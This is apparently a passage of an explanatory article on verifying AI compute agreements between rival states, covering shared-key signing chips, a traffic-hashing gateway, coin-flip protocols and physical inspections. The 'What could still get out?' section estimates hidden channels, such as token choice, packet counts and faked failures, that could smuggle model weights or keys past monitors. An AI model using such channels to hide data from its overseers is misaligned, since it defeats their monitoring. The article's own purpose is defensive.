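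TALUS works with any number of chips and produces standard ML-DSA signatures, so a Verifier doesn't need new software. One version relies on a trusted execution environment, which could steal the key if it were malicious, so rivals would again have to trust one chip. The other needs an honest majority. With five chips it tolerates two malicious ones, while Myst would tolerate four.

TALUS also limits how often a key can sign. It adds up random numbers from several chips, and the totals are unevenly distributed, so each signature reveals a little about the key. Doing one of ML-DSA's checks before signing causes a second, more serious leak, so owners have to replace the key after about 16,000 signatures. A key would last 45 years at one report a day, but only about five months at 100 a day.

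The design has already needed repairs. In July, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed how to recover keys from an earlier version, partly because that version published some values without the noise that should have hidden the secrets in them. *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, 2026) followed in August. According to the revised TALUS paper, Jo found that an attacker could get two groups of chips to sign with the same secret random value. With small numbers, if that value is 5 and the key is 3, challenges of 2 and 4 give 5 + 2·3 = 11 and 5 + 4·3 = 17. The results differ by 6 and the challenges by 2, so the attacker can calculate the key as 6/2 = 3. The revised version assigns each random value to one group, which must erase it after use. Rivals would be unwise to rely on TALUS until it has survived much more scrutiny.

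### A gateway with no shared processor

If the AI chip misreports its workload, even uncompromised signing chips may sign the false report, and adding more of them doesn't solve this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the data centre's traffic instead. A Secure Gateway Device on every link between the data centre and the outside world would give the Verifier hashes of the data that passes through.

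The Verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the Prover has to send the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that the result has the same hash. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. A Prover could still train a secret model, but would have trouble getting it out of the building.

Both sides have reason to distrust the gateway. The Prover might hide messages in the traffic, and the Verifier might use the link for hashes to steal the Prover's data. Outgoing data therefore goes through several steps:

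- A filter overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could choose freely. Cankaya and colleagues call it an active warden, an idea that goes back to Simmons's prisoners.
- The filter releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing can't carry a message.
- The Verifier's processor hashes the contents and sends the hashes out on a separate optical fibre.
- A device that the Prover controls releases the hashes on a fixed schedule too.

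Each side watches the other's equipment through passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two to give the watcher a copy of the signal. A splitter has no processor or software to tamper with. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the watcher from sending anything back.

The Prover knows what data went through, so it can compute each hash itself and compare it with the one the Verifier's processor sent. If the processor sent a stolen secret in place of a hash, the Prover would see that the two didn't match. The Verifier uses another splitter to check that the Prover's timing device hasn't changed the hashes. The processors can come from suppliers that the other side distrusts, because each output has only one correct value and both sides know that value.

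A hash can still reveal a short text. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and a typical model chooses from about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered one token in a standard message, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing 100 packets together.

### Flipping a coin with a rival

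The filter can't set every header field to zero. Some fields, such as the starting number of an internet connection, have to be unpredictable, or an outsider could hijack the connection. But if one side chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them. The two sides therefore use a coin-flip protocol:

1. Each side's device picks a random value and commits to it, for example by sending a hash of the value combined with a long random number.
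2. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their values and check them against the commitments.
3. They combine the values with XOR, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ.

If the Prover picks 1011 and the Verifier picks 0110, the result is 1101. Suppose the Prover cheats by always picking 1011, while the Verifier picks at random. Each of the Verifier's 16 possible values gives a different result, so all 16 results are equally likely. The Prover can't adjust its value to suit the Verifier's, because it committed to its own before seeing the Verifier's. The same is true the other way round, so the result is random as long as one side is honest and has a good random number generator.

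The devices prepare long lists of these numbers in advance, so packets don't have to wait. Both sides can use their splitters to check that the filter takes the numbers in order.

Whoever reveals last has an advantage, though. Once the Prover has revealed 1011, the Verifier can work out that the result will be 1101. If it wants a different result, it can fake a crash and ask to start again. When the flip produces a single bit, one restart raises the Verifier's chance of getting the bit it wants from 50% to 75%.

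As with joint nonces, the remedy is to require a device that crashes to come back with the value it had already committed to. Long lists also help, because a cheat who restarts must discard a whole list. Ten restarts give a choice among 11 lists, and that choice can carry at most about 3.5 hidden bits.

### What could still get out?

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much a Prover with 200,000 GPUs could still smuggle out through the gateway.

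| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in the models' answers | 40 megabits a second | Make the computation exactly repeatable |
| Number of packets sent every 10 milliseconds | 19 bits each time | Fix the number for each connection |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for suspicious failure rates |

The order of the packets could carry even more than their number, so the filter would have to fix that as well.

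The models' answers are the biggest problem. Running a model twice on the same question can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. The checking facility has to allow for these differences, so the Prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, that adds up to 40 megabits a second across all the GPUs, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every GPU answers questions at full speed and the Prover controls all the answers. Some AI developers have made their models' output exactly repeatable on the same hardware and settings, which could close most of this channel.

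Even a much smaller leak would be enough to reveal a key. At 0.1 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits in 2,560 tokens, or a few pages of text. A vendor state's chips might hide their keys in a model's answers, and the state's agents could collect them by posing as customers. The gateway is therefore much better at stopping a Prover from exporting a model than at stopping a vendor from stealing a key. But the gateway's evidence doesn't depend on the AI chips' keys, so a vendor can't use stolen keys to falsify the hashes.

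The checking facility also needs hardware that the Verifier can trust. If it uses the same chips as the data centre, a hidden payload might make them confirm a false result. Baker and colleagues suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on the Verifier's chips. The original chips could also be emulated in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at about 10,000 times.

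Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device or tested it as a whole when they published the design in June 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100,000 megabits a second. Other researchers have built filters that work at full speed, and optical splitters are standard equipment. Specialists would still need to attack the complete system to learn how well the parts work together.

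### If a key or a chip fails anyway

Revoking a stolen key, as Baker and colleagues propose, doesn't stop the thief from backdating forged reports. Rivals could guard against this by exchanging hashes of all reports as they arrive, since a forgery made later would not match any of them. They should also keep their own list of revoked keys, because a hostile chipmaker could leave a stolen key off its list.

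A divided key makes it easier to drop a suspect maker. In Myst, each old chip can split its share into random pieces, one for every chip in a new group. Each new chip adds up the pieces it receives. The new shares have the same total as the old ones, so the public key stays the same. Once the honest chips in the old group have deleted their shares, copies of the other old shares are useless. Handing each old share to one new chip would be unsafe, because bad chips in the two groups might together have all the shares.

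If the hardware itself is flawed, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier use other evidence, such as power sensors, instead of relying on the chip. The Verifier estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and compares this with how long the chips were running. In the earlier example, the estimate would have to be accurate to within about 14% to reveal a secret run of one million chip-hours among the 7.2 million available each month. That is difficult because AI chips may use anything from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed. A vendor could also secretly make the chips faster than their published specification, which would leave spare time for undeclared work.

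A large secret AI project may also be hard to hide from whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies, because many people would work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Some hardware trojans may be hard to hide for the same reason. One expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because it needs several approvals. However, a payload included in the original design would not need such a change. A state could also use a small, carefully vetted team, and AI may reduce the number of people it needs.

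| Approach | Main cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Key divided among makers | A signing chip from each maker | At least one chip is sound, and no attacker can reach all the makers |
| Secure Gateway Device | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration; at most about €22.5 million for disks to store a year of data from 100,000 GPUs | All traffic goes through the device, and the Verifier can trust the reruns |
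| Revoking keys | Replacing keys and rechecking old reports | Somebody notices the theft |
| Power sensors | Up to one sensor per AI chip, or one per rack with less precision | The Verifier can estimate how efficiently the chips ran |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Little new technology | Somebody who knows talks, or fails to hide it |

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order" and argue that physical inspections can often replace technical methods. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the Prover let them in. They could make it much harder to move chips to a secret site, though they couldn't see what a chip was computing.

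These methods back each other up only if they don't share a weakness. A power meter that signs its readings with a chip from the suspect vendor is no more trustworthy than the AI chip it is checking. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides have examined. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample, which is much easier for a power meter than for a GPU.
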